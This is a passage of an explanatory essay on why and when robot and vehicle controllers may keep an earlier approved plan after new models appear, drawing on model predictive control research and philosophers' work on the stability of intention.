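*Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (Cherenson, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) adds limits on resources, such as battery charge, that run down and that the robot can renew in certain places. It also replaces the hand-designed backup controller with a program that searches for efficient routes back to those places. Its proof assumes that the area known to be safe never shrinks.

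The simulated aircraft has no satellite navigation and estimates its position with a camera. The error in the estimate grows by 3 cm for every metre flown and returns to zero at a landmark. The error must stay within 9 m, so the aircraft can fly at most 300 m between landmarks. It must also keep at least eight recognisable ground features in view. Because it has fixed wings and can't stop in the air, every committed trajectory has to end in a circle around a landmark.

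The direct route to the goal crossed a part of the field with too few features, so the aircraft turned back and mapped more of the field. It then returned to the start to reset its error and eventually reached the goal by way of a landmark it had discovered, staying within both limits throughout. When Cherenson and colleagues cut the error limit to 5 m, or about 167 m of flying, the aircraft again stayed within the limits, but it kept flying out and coming back without ever reaching the goal. The proof guarantees only that the aircraft has a safe way to continue, which may not help it reach the goal.

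In *Provably Safe Stein Variational Clarity-Aware Informative Planning*, Naveed, Sahai and colleagues (2025) give gatekeeper several nominal trajectories at once, and it selects the best-scoring safe combination. In 100 randomised simulations with obstacles, the robot spent on average 2.94% of its time in collision when the planner merely penalised collisions, and none when gatekeeper checked the trajectories. Generating the six-second trajectories took 70 ms, and checking them took about 40 ms more. They also flew a real quadrotor indoors, with 17 cameras tracking its position. The simulations show the benefit of the complete check, but they don't separate the benefit of keeping the old trajectory from that of rejecting bad new ones.

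### MADER's drones plan around one another

Other agents may depend on an old plan. In *MADER* (Tordesillas and How, 2020), each drone in a group plans its own flight at its own pace and sends the others its committed trajectory, which they treat as an obstacle when they plan theirs.

A drone keeps its previous trajectory in any of four cases:

- Its new trajectory would collide with one that another drone committed to in the meantime.
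- Another drone announces a trajectory while it is checking for such collisions.
- It finds no acceptable trajectory.
- It takes longer to plan than it had allowed.

The time limit matters because the drone plans from a point slightly ahead of its current position. If planning takes too long, the drone will already have passed the point where the new trajectory begins.

Keeping the old trajectory is safe because it was free of collisions when the drone committed to it, and every drone that has replanned since has avoided it. An improvised stop could cause a collision, because another drone may have planned to fly through that spot a second later. Each trajectory also ends with a planned stop. If a drone reaches the end without a new trajectory, it waits there, and the others plan around it.

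The proof assumes that messages arrive without delay and that no two drones commit at exactly the same moment. It also covers only collisions between the drones. Tordesillas and How note that stopping does not guarantee safety among moving obstacles, because the obstacles don't take the drone's plans into account.

In simulation, Tordesillas and How had eight drones swap places in a square eight metres across. Over five runs, the closest any two drones came was about 47 cm from centre to centre, or 1.58 times the distance at which the 30 cm wide drones would touch. The swap took 10.3 s on average, including planning time.

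### Restarting from the predicted state

Wabersich and Zeilinger's proof holds only if disturbances are bounded, but many stochastic models allow disturbances of any size. If gusts of wind follow a normal distribution, for example, a very large gust is unlikely but possible. Designers then require only that the system stay within its limits with high probability. A rare gust can still push it to a state from which no plan meets even that requirement.

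Some stochastic controllers start the new plan from the state the old plan predicted, although they have measured a different one. The old plan, shifted forward one step, begins at that state by construction, so it is acceptable again and the controller always has a plan to follow. Feedback still steers the real system towards the planned path.

The drawback is that the approved probability is an average over all flights, so it can understate the risk on a particular flight. Suppose a drone approves a flight with a 1% chance of leaving its corridor. A gust that occurs on 2% of flights raises the chance to 30%, so flights with the gust contribute 0.6 percentage points to the average, and all other flights contribute the remaining 0.4. A drone that has just met the gust has a 30% chance of leaving the corridor, but its controller may continue with the plan because it was approved at 1%.

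### A plan that already contains its safe ending

Each approved plan already contains a safe ending, which the controller checked before taking the first step. SafeMPC's plan ends with a return to the safe region, the plan for Cherenson's aircraft ends with a circle around a landmark, and a MADER drone's plan ends with a stop that it has shared with the other drones.

A road vehicle's plan often ends in a stop. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) describes a planner in which each trajectory consists of one interval of intended driving followed by a fail-safe manoeuvre. The car drives the intended part only if the whole trajectory passes the safety check. If the planner can't find a trajectory that passes, the car switches to the fail-safe manoeuvre from the previous step. To account for vehicles the car can't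 see, the check assumes a hidden vehicle at each relevant edge of the car's view, with a range of possible positions, directions and speeds, and works out everywhere that vehicle could get to.

A controller with no plan to fall back on may start braking too late to avoid a collision. The main controller that Han and Han propose looks only one step of 0.05 s ahead and stores no plan. It reached the goal in 1,820 of 2,500 runs and ran out of acceptable commands in 670. In those 670 runs, Han and Han then had the vehicle brake in a straight line, and it still hit something in 651. The simulated vehicle can't go slower than 0.2 m/s, so these runs don't show whether a full stop would have avoided the collisions.

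Han and Han also tested an optional version that always keeps a saved plan, on 200 other simulated fields. It chooses from 49 short manoeuvres, each leading into a straight path that it has verified as clear. The vehicle had a valid plan throughout all 200 runs, and in 91 of them it reached the goal before it needed the saved plan. The tests assumed ideal conditions, in which predictions for every disc were exact and computation took no time. For less ideal conditions, their 2026 proof adds a requirement that earlier designs often left to the engineer. Each new plan must match the time and the vehicle's condition when it takes over, including commands that have not yet taken effect. The saved plan must last until the new one has been computed.

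The yard robot's 9:00 route has no such ending, since it runs to a gate that may be locked. Suppose the robot had approved only one metre of driving at a time, each followed by a stop that it had checked. When replanning failed at 9:05, following the last approved plan would have meant driving at most another metre and then stopping. The robot would not have had to choose between the old plan and a stop, because the plan would have included one. But it would have checked that metre and the stopping place only against the models it was using when it approved the plan.

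## What happens to that guarantee when a new model appears?

The guarantee holds only if the old plan also passes the checks under the new model. The proof for the shifted plan reuses checks that the controller made one step earlier, so it works only if new information never makes the future look worse than it did then. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation on robots in unfamiliar surroundings, recursive feasibility assumes that the prediction model and its updates are consistent with the real system and its sensors. Control theorists have stated this condition precisely for sets of models and for forecasts of other road users.

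### A set of models that may only shrink

In robust adaptive MPC, a controller learns about a system while controlling it, and its plans have to work for every description that it hasn't ruled out. Lu, Cannon and Koksal-Rivet (2020), in *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control*, study systems of the form

$$x_{t+1} = A(\theta)x_t + B(\theta)u_t + w_t$$

Here θ stands for constants that the controller doesn't know, such as how strongly a machine responds to a command, and w is a disturbance from a known set W. At time t the controller still considers a set Θ_t of values possible. Each plan comes with a series of regions, 𝒳₀ to 𝒳_N, and every region has to lead into the next:

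$$A(\theta)x + B(\theta)u + w \in \mathcal{X}_{k+1} \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{X}_k,\ w \in W,\ \theta \in \Theta_t$$

The regions must also lie within the system's limits, and the last one must lead back into itself.

One step later, the controller drops the first region and repeats the last. It has already checked every link in this chain for all values in Θ_{t−1}, so it has nothing new to check if

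$$\Theta_t \subseteq \Theta_{t-1}$$

Suppose Θ_t contains one value that Θ_{t−1} did not. The system may land outside the next region under that value, and the proof then fails at the line that reuses the old plan's remaining states and actions. The proof may also fail at the line that keeps the system in the terminal safe set, because the controller never checked the last region against the new value.

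Lu and colleagues build their sets so that this can't happen. After each step, the controller finds the values of θ in the current set that could have produced the observed movement under some permitted disturbance. It then replaces the set with a simple shape that contains all of these values and lies inside the old set. If the true value was in Θ₀ at the start, it stays in every later set.

The yard robot's cut-off, by contrast, excluded the drain model at 9:00 for being improbable. No observation had contradicted the model, so it could come back at 9:05. If the robot dropped models only when observations refuted them, the drain model would have been in its set all along.

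Dropping only refuted models doesn't help if the true one was missing from the start. Suppose a car's set of models covers braking rates from 6 to 9 m/s², and the car measures 5 m/s² with an error of at most 0.5. The true rate must then be between 4.5 and 5.5, which rules out every model in the set. The designer can add models with lower rates, but that enlarges the set, so the proof no longer applies to the plan in progress.

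### A forecast that may only relax

A car's limits also depend on where other people might go, which the designer can't know in advance. Batkovic, Falcone and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Trajectory Tracking in Uncertain Environments*, express such a limit as a function g that must not rise above zero. For a car that has to stay behind a pedestrian, g could be the car's planned position minus the nearest position that the pedestrian might occupy. They write g_{n|k} for the limit at time n as forecast at time k, and require

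$$g_{n|k+1}(x_{n|k},u_{n|k}) \le g_{n|k}(x_{n|k},u_{n|k}) \quad \text{for all } n \ge k$$

Both sides use the states and actions of the old plan. The condition therefore allows the forecast to become stricter elsewhere, as long as it doesn't become stricter along the path that the car might have to fall back on. In the proof, it supplies the line

$$g_{n|k+1} \le g_{n|k} \le 0$$

which carries the old approval over to the new forecast. Without the left-hand inequality, the car knows only that the plan satisfied yesterday's forecast, so to speak, and not the current one.

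The condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose the plan puts the car at the 30 m mark at a certain time, and a pedestrian's nearest possible position in the forecast is 32 m, so g is −2. If the next forecast moves that position to 31 m, g rises to −1. This breaks the condition, but the plan still passes. It fails only if the pedestrian's nearest possible position drops below 30 m.

Batkovic and colleagues satisfy the condition by forecasting everywhere a road user could reach. Suppose the assumed top speed of a pedestrian walking towards the road is 2 m/s. The forecast for three seconds ahead then extends 6 m from where they stand. If they walk 1.5 m in the first second, they can cover at most 4 m in the next two, and the total of 5.5 m is inside the original forecast. But if they run 3 m in the first second, the same assumed speed gives a total of up to 7 m, which is outside it. Each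 new forecast is therefore guaranteed to lie inside the previous one only if the assumed top speed is correct.

### Did the approval cover the models that now disagree?

Replanning can fail without any new model. The car from the last section is travelling at 20 m/s with a plan to coast for 0.5 s and then brake. After 0.25 s, a new plan to coast for another half-second before braking fails under the most pessimistic model, which has brakes of 6 m/s². The new plan passes under a model with brakes of 9 m/s², since the car would need only 32.2 m of the 40 m left before the obstruction. Both models were in the set when the controller approved the old plan, and the rest of that plan passes under both, so the car can carry on with it.

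If the car instead receives a new model with a braking rate of 5 m/s², the old approval doesn't cover that model. Only a new check can determine whether the plan is safe or fatal, however recent the approval is.

A controller can't tell these situations apart just from the failure of replanning. It can if it stores each approved plan with the set of models used to check it. When replanning fails, the controller compares the current set of models with the stored one. If every current model is in the stored set and the system is where the plan predicted, the approval still holds. Otherwise, the controller needs to test the plan only against the new models.

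### The car's brakes may be weaker than it thought

Suppose the new model arrives just after the approval, while the car is still 45 m from the obstruction. Under the old plan, the car coasts for 10 m before the brakes take effect.

| Braking rate | Distance needed by old plan | Outcome | Distance needed if braking at once | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 43.3 m | Stops 1.7 m short | 33.3 m | Stops 11.7 m short |
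| 5 m/s² | 50 m | Hits at about 7 m/s | 40 m | Stops 5 m short |
| 4 m/s² | 60 m | Hits at about 11 m/s | 50 m | Hits at about 6 m/s |

At 5 m/s², the car avoids the collision only if it abandons the old plan quickly. Braking at once leaves 5 m to spare, which the car covers in 0.25 s at its current speed. If the controller spends longer than that looking for a better plan, no plan will be acceptable under the new model.

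At 4 m/s² the car will hit the obstruction whatever it does, but braking at once lowers the impact speed from about 11 m/s (39 km/h) under the old plan to about 6 m/s (23 km/h). Since the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, the old plan's collision has about three times the energy. A test that only labels plans acceptable or unacceptable would reject both and give the controller no reason to prefer braking at once.

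The old plan's 1.7 m margin is enough to avoid a collision at any braking rate down to about 5.7 m/s², even though the controller planned only for rates of 6 or more. Between about 4.4 and 5.7 m/s², the car avoids a collision only if it brakes at once. Once the car has finished coasting, the old plan and the emergency response are the same, so they no longer conflict.

### Paying for caution from the start

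A designer can include more models in the set at the outset, so that fewer new ones appear later. If the yard robot had used a cut-off of 98% instead of 95%, it would have kept the drain model at 9:00, and any route it approved would have remained acceptable when the patch appeared. But it might have had to take a longer route, or stay at the door because it found no acceptable route.

If the designer assumes weaker brakes, the car must drive more slowly, even on days when its brakes are good. Suppose it must always be able to coast for half a second and still stop within 45 m. If the designer assumes brakes of at least 6 m/s², the car may travel at 20.4 m/s, or 73 km/h. The limit drops to about 68 km/h for brakes of at least 5 m/s² and 61 km/h for at least 4 m/s².

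If the system changes over time, the present set can't simply shrink. Brakes fade as they heat up, so a rate that the car has ruled out may become the true one. *Adaptive MPC under Time Varying Uncertainty* (2019) therefore applies the condition separately to each future moment:

$$\Theta_{k|t+1} \subseteq \Theta_{k|t}$$

Θ_{k|t} is the set of values that the controller at time t considers possible at the later time k. Suppose the brakes can now provide a deceleration of at least 6 m/s², and this can fall by at most 0.1 m/s² per second. The controller therefore plans for at least 5.7 m/s² in three seconds' time. A second later, it measures at least 5.95 m/s². This is lower than before, but the minimum forecast for the same future moment has risen to 5.75 m/s². The old plan allowed for 5.7 m/s², so it is still valid.

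This works only with a known limit on how fast the system can change. *Adaptive model predictive control for constrained, linear time varying systems* (2017) also requires the end of each plan to satisfy the limits for every value the system could ever have. According to the paper, its guarantees come from making the controller more conservative. Some of that caution may be needed more for the proof than for the system. *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control* (2019) describes a less conservative way to bound the uncertainty, but the paper's proof can't be applied to that method.

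Worst-case forecasts of other road users also limit where the car can plan to go. Batkovic and colleagues require the car's plan to stay within sensor range and, like Orzechowski and colleagues' planner, to allow for road users that the car can't see. *Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments* (Batkovic, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to a real test vehicle and shows that the region free of possible collisions shrinks drastically as the forecast reaches further ahead.

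To keep the forecast from filling the whole road, they assume that pedestrians follow pavements and crossings, which they call a somewhat strict assumption. Crossing between parked cars then counts as a new model. They also define a car that has stopped in a suitable place as safe, even if a pedestrian could walk into it. New forecasts can't overturn the end of the plan, but this is partly because the designer has chosen to ignore them there.

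Designers can accept a small risk in return for a smaller set of disturbances to plan for. *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023) estimates this set from data. If a plan exists now, one exists at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. Because the data may be unrepresentative, this guarantee itself holds only with confidence at least 1 − γ. It covers a single step, unlike SafeMPC's guarantee, which covers the whole run.

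### Checking the old plan against each new model

A controller can retest its fallback whenever its information changes, instead of trying to anticipate everything. *OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that might meet moving obstacles hidden from view. Its filter doesn't change the robot's commands as long as a backup manoeuvre would keep the robot clear of everywhere a hidden obstacle could reach.

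Between sensor updates, the forecast for any given moment must not grow, which is Batkovic's condition applied to regions of space. At an update the forecast can jump, for instance when a new blind spot opens. The robot's current state must then pass the check again under the new forecast, though the robot may switch to a different backup manoeuvre. The theorem assumes that the state passes but does not ensure it. If the check fails, the robot has lost its guarantee but can detect this.

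The check is fast. In simulations with a wheeled robot and 30 small moving obstacles, the filter took 4.5 ms per update on average, while four planners that allowed for hidden obstacles took between 8.7 and 117.5 ms. A delay of 117.5 ms would use up nearly half of the quarter of a second that the car with 5 m/s² brakes has to react.

The robot completed its course in 86 of 100 runs at that density. A second robot, with slower braking responses, did so in 70 of 100 runs with 50 obstacles. The other runs ended in a collision or with no admissible command. These failures don't contradict the theorem, because the filter checked the manoeuvre only at sampled moments and so the simulations did not meet all of the theorem's conditions. When Kim and colleagues relaxed the requirement on where the second robot's backup manoeuvre ends, the robot succeeded more often among dense obstacles, but without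 the guarantee.

### When no plan passes under the new model

*Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications* (Prignoli, Quan and colleagues, 2025) reports that real traffic often violates Batkovic's condition. Its controller checks for violations at every step by comparing the new forecast with the previous one. If another vehicle is closer than predicted, the controller relaxes comfort limits, starting with the least important, and keeps the limits that prevent collisions.

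The simulations covered two motorway scenarios based on recorded driving. In both, another vehicle suddenly cuts in. In one, giving up the usual following distance was not enough, so the controller also allowed harder braking until the danger had passed. In the other, braking alone was not enough, so the controller allowed sharper steering to change lanes. Two scenarios can't show how often the method would work on the road. If the forecast changes by more than a set amount, the algorithm reports failure and exits without specifying what the car should do next.

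Comfort limits leave a useful reserve when an obstacle is too close, because the car can brake harder than it normally would. This doesn't help when the new model concerns the brakes, because a car that can manage only 4 m/s² has no harder braking in reserve.

In *Self-Tuning Tube-based Model Predictive Control*, Tranos, Russo and Proutiere (2022) have their controller return to an earlier set of models when it can't find a plan with its latest one. It uses the most recent set that yields a plan. They introduce this rule mainly for their mathematical analysis and expect it to matter rarely, since the designer can make the chance of excluding the true system very small. It would be a bad general rule for agents whose sets can grow. In the 4 m/s² case, the car would find no acceptable plan, return to the set in which all brakes manage 6 m/s², approve coasting and hit the obstruction at 11 m/s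 instead of 6 m/s.

A controller can also choose the plan least likely to break a limit, as in *Minimization of Constraint Violation Probability in Model Predictive Control* (2020). That controller always has a solution, even after the range of possible disturbances changes, but a "feasible" plan may now be very likely to break the limit. The criterion also doesn't account for how severe a violation is. At 4 m/s², a collision is certain whether the plan is to coast first or brake at once, so this criterion alone can't choose between them.

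### A guarantee for the next step only

Some protection can survive a bad forecast. *Network Epidemic Control via Model Predictive Control* (Talaei, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that sets isolation rates each week for 14 Massachusetts counties, planning seven weeks ahead. Every week of the plan must reduce infections by at least 2.3% a day, or about 15% a week.

Whether infections decline this week depends on how many people are still susceptible and how easily the disease is spreading. The controller is assumed to have correct values for both, and the number of susceptible people can only fall during the week. If the controller has found a plan, infections will therefore decline this week, even if its forecasts for later weeks are wrong and the model is recalibrated next Monday.

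But it can leave the controller without a plan for next week. To rule this out, Talaei and colleagues need either exact forecasts or upper limits on susceptibility and transmission that later forecasts never raise. For transmission, they write

$$\bar\beta_{m+1,j} \le \bar\beta_{m,j+1}$$

where the left side is the limit for a future week as forecast next week, and the right side is the limit for the same week as forecast now.

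In a simulation by Talaei and colleagues, a variant raised transmission by 80% on day 28, while officials could increase isolation rates by only 0.2 a week. A controller that looked just one step ahead couldn't tighten isolation fast enough, and infections peaked at roughly 170,000. The controller that looked seven weeks ahead began tightening two weeks before the variant arrived. It kept infections falling throughout and imposed less than half the total isolation burden. When the researchers replaced its strict requirement on the rate of decline with a moderate penalty for missing it, the controller fell short at 13 of 14 weekly checks.

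The seven-week controller's forecast included the variant, so the simulation shows the value of a correct warning but doesn't test a surprise. Without that warning, the same limit on weekly changes could have trapped this controller too.

A guarantee for one step is more useful in an epidemic than on the road, because a week of falling infections is a benefit whatever happens afterwards. A car 45 m from an obstruction can coast for a quarter of a second without hitting it, however weak the brakes are, but if they can slow the car at only 5 m/s², coasting uses up its entire margin for stopping.

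## Why would a rational agent keep a plan it might not choose afresh?

The proofs from control theory show when an old plan is safe to follow, but an agent starting again might still choose a different one. Philosophers of action ask why a rational agent would keep the old plan anyway. Michael Bratman gave the best-known answer. He treats an intention to do something later as a state of mind in its own right. Unlike a wish, an intention settles whether the agent will do the thing, so the agent turns to working out how to do it.

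In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman asks why people form intentions for the future instead of waiting until the time comes. One reason is that thinking takes time, which they may not have when they need to act. Another is that they have to coordinate with other people and with their own later activities.

Suppose a traveller plans to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening and to see an old friend that afternoon. Because of the flight, the traveller has to decide how to get to the airport. The visit rules out the afternoon limousine, leaving only a cab or a bus. Neither plan could guide this choice if the traveller kept asking whether to fly on Sunday at all.

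Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best given present knowledge, and saw no general reason to act on it if that knowledge turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks the comparison is misleading, because people often do well to carry out a plan that they would rightly have dropped if they had reconsidered it.

### When is it worth thinking again?

Anyone who learns that a theatre has closed can't go on intending to see a play there. Other news, such as a glowing review, only confirms the plan. Bratman is mainly interested in the cases in between, such as finding that the tickets cost more than expected or that a string quartet is playing the same evening. News like this gives the theatregoer some reason to reconsider but doesn't oblige them to.

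Suppose someone would enjoy the quartet five dollars' worth more than what they had planned, but doesn't know it yet. To reconsider, they would have to look up the programme, find the hall and rearrange supper, and they would pay eight dollars to avoid that trouble. They would switch if they reconsidered, but they are better off not reconsidering. If the quartet were worth twenty dollars more to them, reconsidering would be worth the trouble.

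The effort of reconsidering is separate from the effort of turning back. Cullity (2008), in *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality*, describes a shopper in the checkout queue who notices that their toothpaste costs five cents more than a better brand. It may not be worth going back, but the reason is the shopper's place in the queue, and someone choosing afresh from that spot would make the same choice. Similarly, being halfway across the yard can give the yard robot a good reason to go on. But the robot would also take its position into account if it planned afresh, so that position gives the old plan no special standing.

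### Judging the habit

Nobody can work out before every decision whether it is worth thinking about, because that calculation takes time too. People mostly rely on habits that determine which things make them stop and think. Bratman's justification for keeping a plan therefore has two tiers. A habit of reconsidering, or of not reconsidering, is reasonable if it can be expected to serve what the agent wants well enough in the long run. Keeping a plan on a particular occasion is reasonable if it results from a reasonable habit and the agent adopted the plan reasonably.

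Suppose the yard robot sometimes spots what might be a shorter route. Checking takes 3 s, and one check in ten leads to a switch that saves 10 s. Over a hundred sightings, the robot would spend 300 s checking to save 100 s, so a habit of ignoring them is reasonable. On Bratman's account, following the habit is reasonable even on the ten occasions when checking would have saved a net 7 s. A habit of ignoring dark patches on the route would not be reasonable. If one in a hundred is an open drain, ignoring a hundred of them would save 300 s of checking, but the robot would drive into a drain once.

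Bratman also counts predictability among the benefits of a habit of rarely rethinking plans. If you know that a friend rarely rethinks lunch appointments, you will be readier to make one and to go out of your way to keep it. MADER's drones depend on similar predictability, since each one plans around the trajectories the others have committed to.

How firmly an agent should keep to a plan depends partly on its surroundings. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, quotes Bratman's range from someone who reconsiders at the slightest surprise to someone who does so only after an event such as an earthquake. Makowski thinks Bratman's theory leans too far towards inertia, and adds a norm of plasticity, under which a plan should stay flexible enough to fit its environment. In unstable surroundings, such as a yard full of forklifts, this can mean dropping parts of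 the plan without deliberation.

### Following a good habit where it does harm

The two-tier account is open to an objection that J. J. C. Smart made to rule utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if it follows a rule with good consequences. Suppose you made a promise to a dying person on a desert island, and breaking it would now do more good than keeping it. A rule utilitarian would say you should keep it, because keeping promises has good consequences overall. Smart called keeping the promise for that reason "superstitious rule-worship". If you accept the rule only for its consequences, it is hard to see why you should follow it when you know that doing so does harm.

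Bratman replies that habits settle only the cases where it isn't obvious whether reconsidering would be worthwhile. If it is obvious to an agent that it would be, the agent has to reconsider, unless it has some special reason to distrust its own judgement. The robot should therefore take a shortcut that it can plainly see is open, even though it is right to ignore most hints of one.

This answers Smart only to the extent that the agent notices problems. The restriction doesn't make the agent look for them, and a robot whose camera points straight along the planned route will rarely find it obvious that anything is wrong. Bratman counts the mechanisms that detect problems as habits too, so a critic can still fault the robot's designer if making the robot look to the side would have done more good in the long run.

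### Should you drink the toxin?

Edward McClennen thought that Bratman's reasons for stability supported a stronger conclusion than Bratman accepted. His example adapts a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin will make you ill but won't kill you. A machine tests whether you would go through with it, and the money arrives in the morning, before you are due to drink. By the afternoon you have nothing to gain by drinking. But if you are going to change your mind, the machine will detect that and you won't get the money.

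McClennen recommends resolute choice, which means adopting a plan and carrying it out even if you would rather not when the time comes. People who follow this policy drink the toxin, so they are ill for an afternoon but gain a million dollars. McClennen sees the policy as coordination between an earlier and a later self, and Bratman had already counted coordination among the benefits of stable plans. Bratman still would not drink, because by the afternoon drinking would only make him ill.

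Resolute choice also has limits. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, the agent must be able to defend the plan both when planning and when choosing. Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, quotes a further condition from a 1999 paper by Bratman, that the agent has received no unanticipated information and its basic values haven't changed. Someone who accepts the billionaire's offer knows at midnight what the afternoon will be like. But the yard robot didn't know at 9:00 that it would see a dark patch at 9:05, so resolute choice gives it no reason to continue.

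McClennen and his co-author DeHelian replied that McClennen had not argued for following good habits without restriction. They described an alternative that they thought reduces rule-worship just as Bratman's restriction does, and they found nothing in Bratman's central analysis to stop him from adopting it. A defender of resolute choice can also say that the person who drinks weighed the illness at midnight and now refuses to weigh it again, which isn't the same as ignoring it.

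### Does it matter if the agent is a machine?

Bratman's restriction is meant for agents who have to justify both their habits and their particular acts to themselves. Bratman, who had already helped turn his theory into a design for planning software, conjectures that engineers might do without it. An engineer can give such software whichever rules work best in the long run. If a rule against reconsidering works best overall, the engineer can, without inconsistency, have the machine follow it even in cases where it does harm.

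DeHelian and McClennen saw no need for different standards for people and machines, and neither did George Smith, who had commented on an early version of Bratman's paper. Smith argued that stability can be understood as a by-product of scheduling. Any reasoner that takes time to think has to choose what to think about next, and until it has reconsidered a question, its earlier answer stays in force. A robot whose planner needs two seconds for each search will stay on its old route for those two seconds, even if no rule favours that route. Smith added that people can't override all their own rules of reasoning by reflecting on them, so they differ less from machines than Bratman supposed.

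Smith's explanation gives the old plan less support than Bratman's does. If a plan survives only because the agent hasn't got round to reconsidering it, its survival is no evidence that it is good, and a faster planner would replace it sooner. But Smith's appeal to scheduling doesn't explain why people keep plans so that others can rely on them.

Bratman's conjecture gives engineers less freedom than it seems to. He accepts that a rule's consequences determine whether it should include an exception for obvious cases. Where checking takes little effort, as it did for Kim and colleagues' filter, an exception will often be worth having.

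### Resolutions against temptation

Limited time doesn't explain why people stick to plans when they have plenty of time to reconsider. Alberts retells an example of Bratman's in which Ann likes to read after dinner but can't concentrate if she has had more than one beer. Before dinner, she prefers to have one beer and read. But she knows that after the first beer she will prefer a second, and that if she has it, she will regret it later in the evening.

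Richard Holton explains such cases with resolutions, which people form in order to withstand temptation. In *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, deciding to make pizza instead of pasta is an ordinary intention, while someone on a diving board who decides to stop deliberating and jump has made a resolution. Holton thinks temptation often changes people's judgement as well as their desires, so Ann may sincerely believe by the end of her first beer that the book can wait. Her resolution therefore combines an intention to have one beer with a second intention not to let a change of heart deflect her. In *We don't torture*, Holton (2017) applies the idea to moral resolutions, which help people overcome the rationalisations that temptation produces.

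*Resolution and Resolve* (2023) asks why the second intention should hold if the first gives way, since temptation can work on both. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, he argues that resisting temptation takes effort and uses up willpower, much as lifting a weight tires a muscle.

Keeping a resolution may not be rational. As Bales and Handfield (2021) point out, the same act can look rational given a person's present beliefs and desires but irrational given their resolution. Bratman proposes asking how the agent will feel afterwards. Ann will be glad if she stops at one beer and sorry if she doesn't, so she should stop. Someone who drinks the toxin will regret it, so they should abandon the plan to drink it.

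In *Narrative and the Stability of Intention* (2014), Hinchman objects that people can expect a regret they have no reason to heed. He imagines someone who plans to spend a loving week with their parents before joining a cult that will make them hate their parents. They expect to regret the week for the rest of their life, but this is no reason to cancel it. Hinchman also distinguishes regret from disappointment, since a plan can turn out badly even if it wasn't foolish to trust it. He thinks an agent forming an intention should ask whether trusting it will look foolish later.

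Holton accepts that nobody can intend to drink the toxin in a one-off case. But he argues that if such offers were common, it would be rational to acquire a disposition not to reconsider, and that people with this disposition could expect to drink. Hinchman replies that however useful the disposition is, you would still feel like an idiot for drinking, because you could have kept the money and stayed well.

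### Is a dark patch like a second beer?

The yard robot's assessment also shifted after it had settled on a plan, but Ann's reason for holding to her plan doesn't apply to the robot. Ann foresaw the shift in her judgement and made her resolution to deal with it. By the time she wants a second beer, she has learned nothing new about beer or books, whereas the robot's assessment shifted because of a new picture from its camera.

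*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) treats temptation as a disagreement between a resolute self and an irresolute one, and suggests that the disagreement itself may be a reason to doubt the irresolute self's judgement. This is plausible for Ann, because her irresolute self has been drinking. But at 9:05 the robot has the new picture in addition to all the evidence it had at 9:00, so where its two assessments disagree, the earlier one deserves less weight.

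Bratman's test of regret doesn't help the robot much either. Ann knows how she will feel about a second beer, but whether the robot's owner will regret that it drove on depends on whether the drain is open, and the models give different answers to that. Hinchman's version is more useful because it sets the outcome aside. Trusting an approval that never extended to the drain, while a dark patch was in view, may look foolish afterwards even if the cover was in place.

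Some disagreements about facts do resemble temptation. Suppose low sun casts dark shadows across the yard at about nine every morning, and the engineers know this when they approve the route. They could tell the robot in advance to discount dark patches in that light. Bratman's restriction allows this, because the robot would have a special reason to distrust its judgement. But the engineers would need evidence about the sun and the camera, because disagreement among the models doesn't show that the new picture is misleading.

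### Choices that reasons leave open

The case for keeping an earlier plan is stronger when the reasons don't settle which option is best. The stationary robot faced such a choice when it found two new plans and neither was better than the other. In Jean-Paul Sartre's well-known example, a young man in occupied France has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French.

Suppose the young man decides to stay with his mother, reconsiders and decides to fight, then keeps changing his mind until it is too late to do either. Each decision makes sense by itself, but in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), Bratman argues that this shuffling makes him less self-governing over time. When people follow through on a plan, they act together with their earlier selves, something like the way several people act on a shared intention. Their earlier and later intentions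 refer to each other, and the later steps fit the earlier ones. The young man breaks these links each time he changes course. If he cares about governing his own life over time, his first decision gives him a new reason to stay. But a small extra reason may not make staying better than fighting, just as the ten-cent fare rise did not settle the choice between bowling and a picnic.

In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) describes his position as a modest plan conservatism, which doesn't protect a plan from conclusive reasons to change it. In his example, a student who plans to specialise in criminal law would be stubborn to keep to that plan after coming to believe, perhaps because of new information, that there is conclusive reason to switch to tort law.

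John Broome denies that deciding to do something gives a person a reason to do it. In *Are intentions reasons?*, Broome (2001) appeals to the bootstrapping objection that, if decisions gave reasons, people could create reasons for unjustified acts just by deciding on them. Cullity illustrates this with a drug that you wrongly believe will cure you. If deciding to take it gave you a reason to take it, your decision could help make your false belief about your reasons true.

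For Broome, an intention binds a person only until they repudiate it, which they may do without a reason. Altner (2021), in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, explains a later version of this view. A person who intends to do something must go on intending it unless they reconsider, or come to believe that they have done it or that it is impossible. This rules out forgetting the intention. Altner objects that it doesn't rule out the young man's shuffling, because he reconsiders each time.

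The dispute matters less for the robot than for the young man. Switching between routes uses time and battery charge, which gives the robot an ordinary reason to stick to one. Cullity also shows how a decision can matter without adding a reason in favour of the chosen option. Suppose Melbourne and Tasmania are equally good places for a holiday and you can't visit both. Once you have decided on Tasmania, and will go there unless you change your mind, you no longer have sufficient reason to take a map of Melbourne. Your decision hasn't made Tasmania better, and it gives you no reason to keep packing if you hear that the ferry has stopped running.

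### What if an assumption fails?

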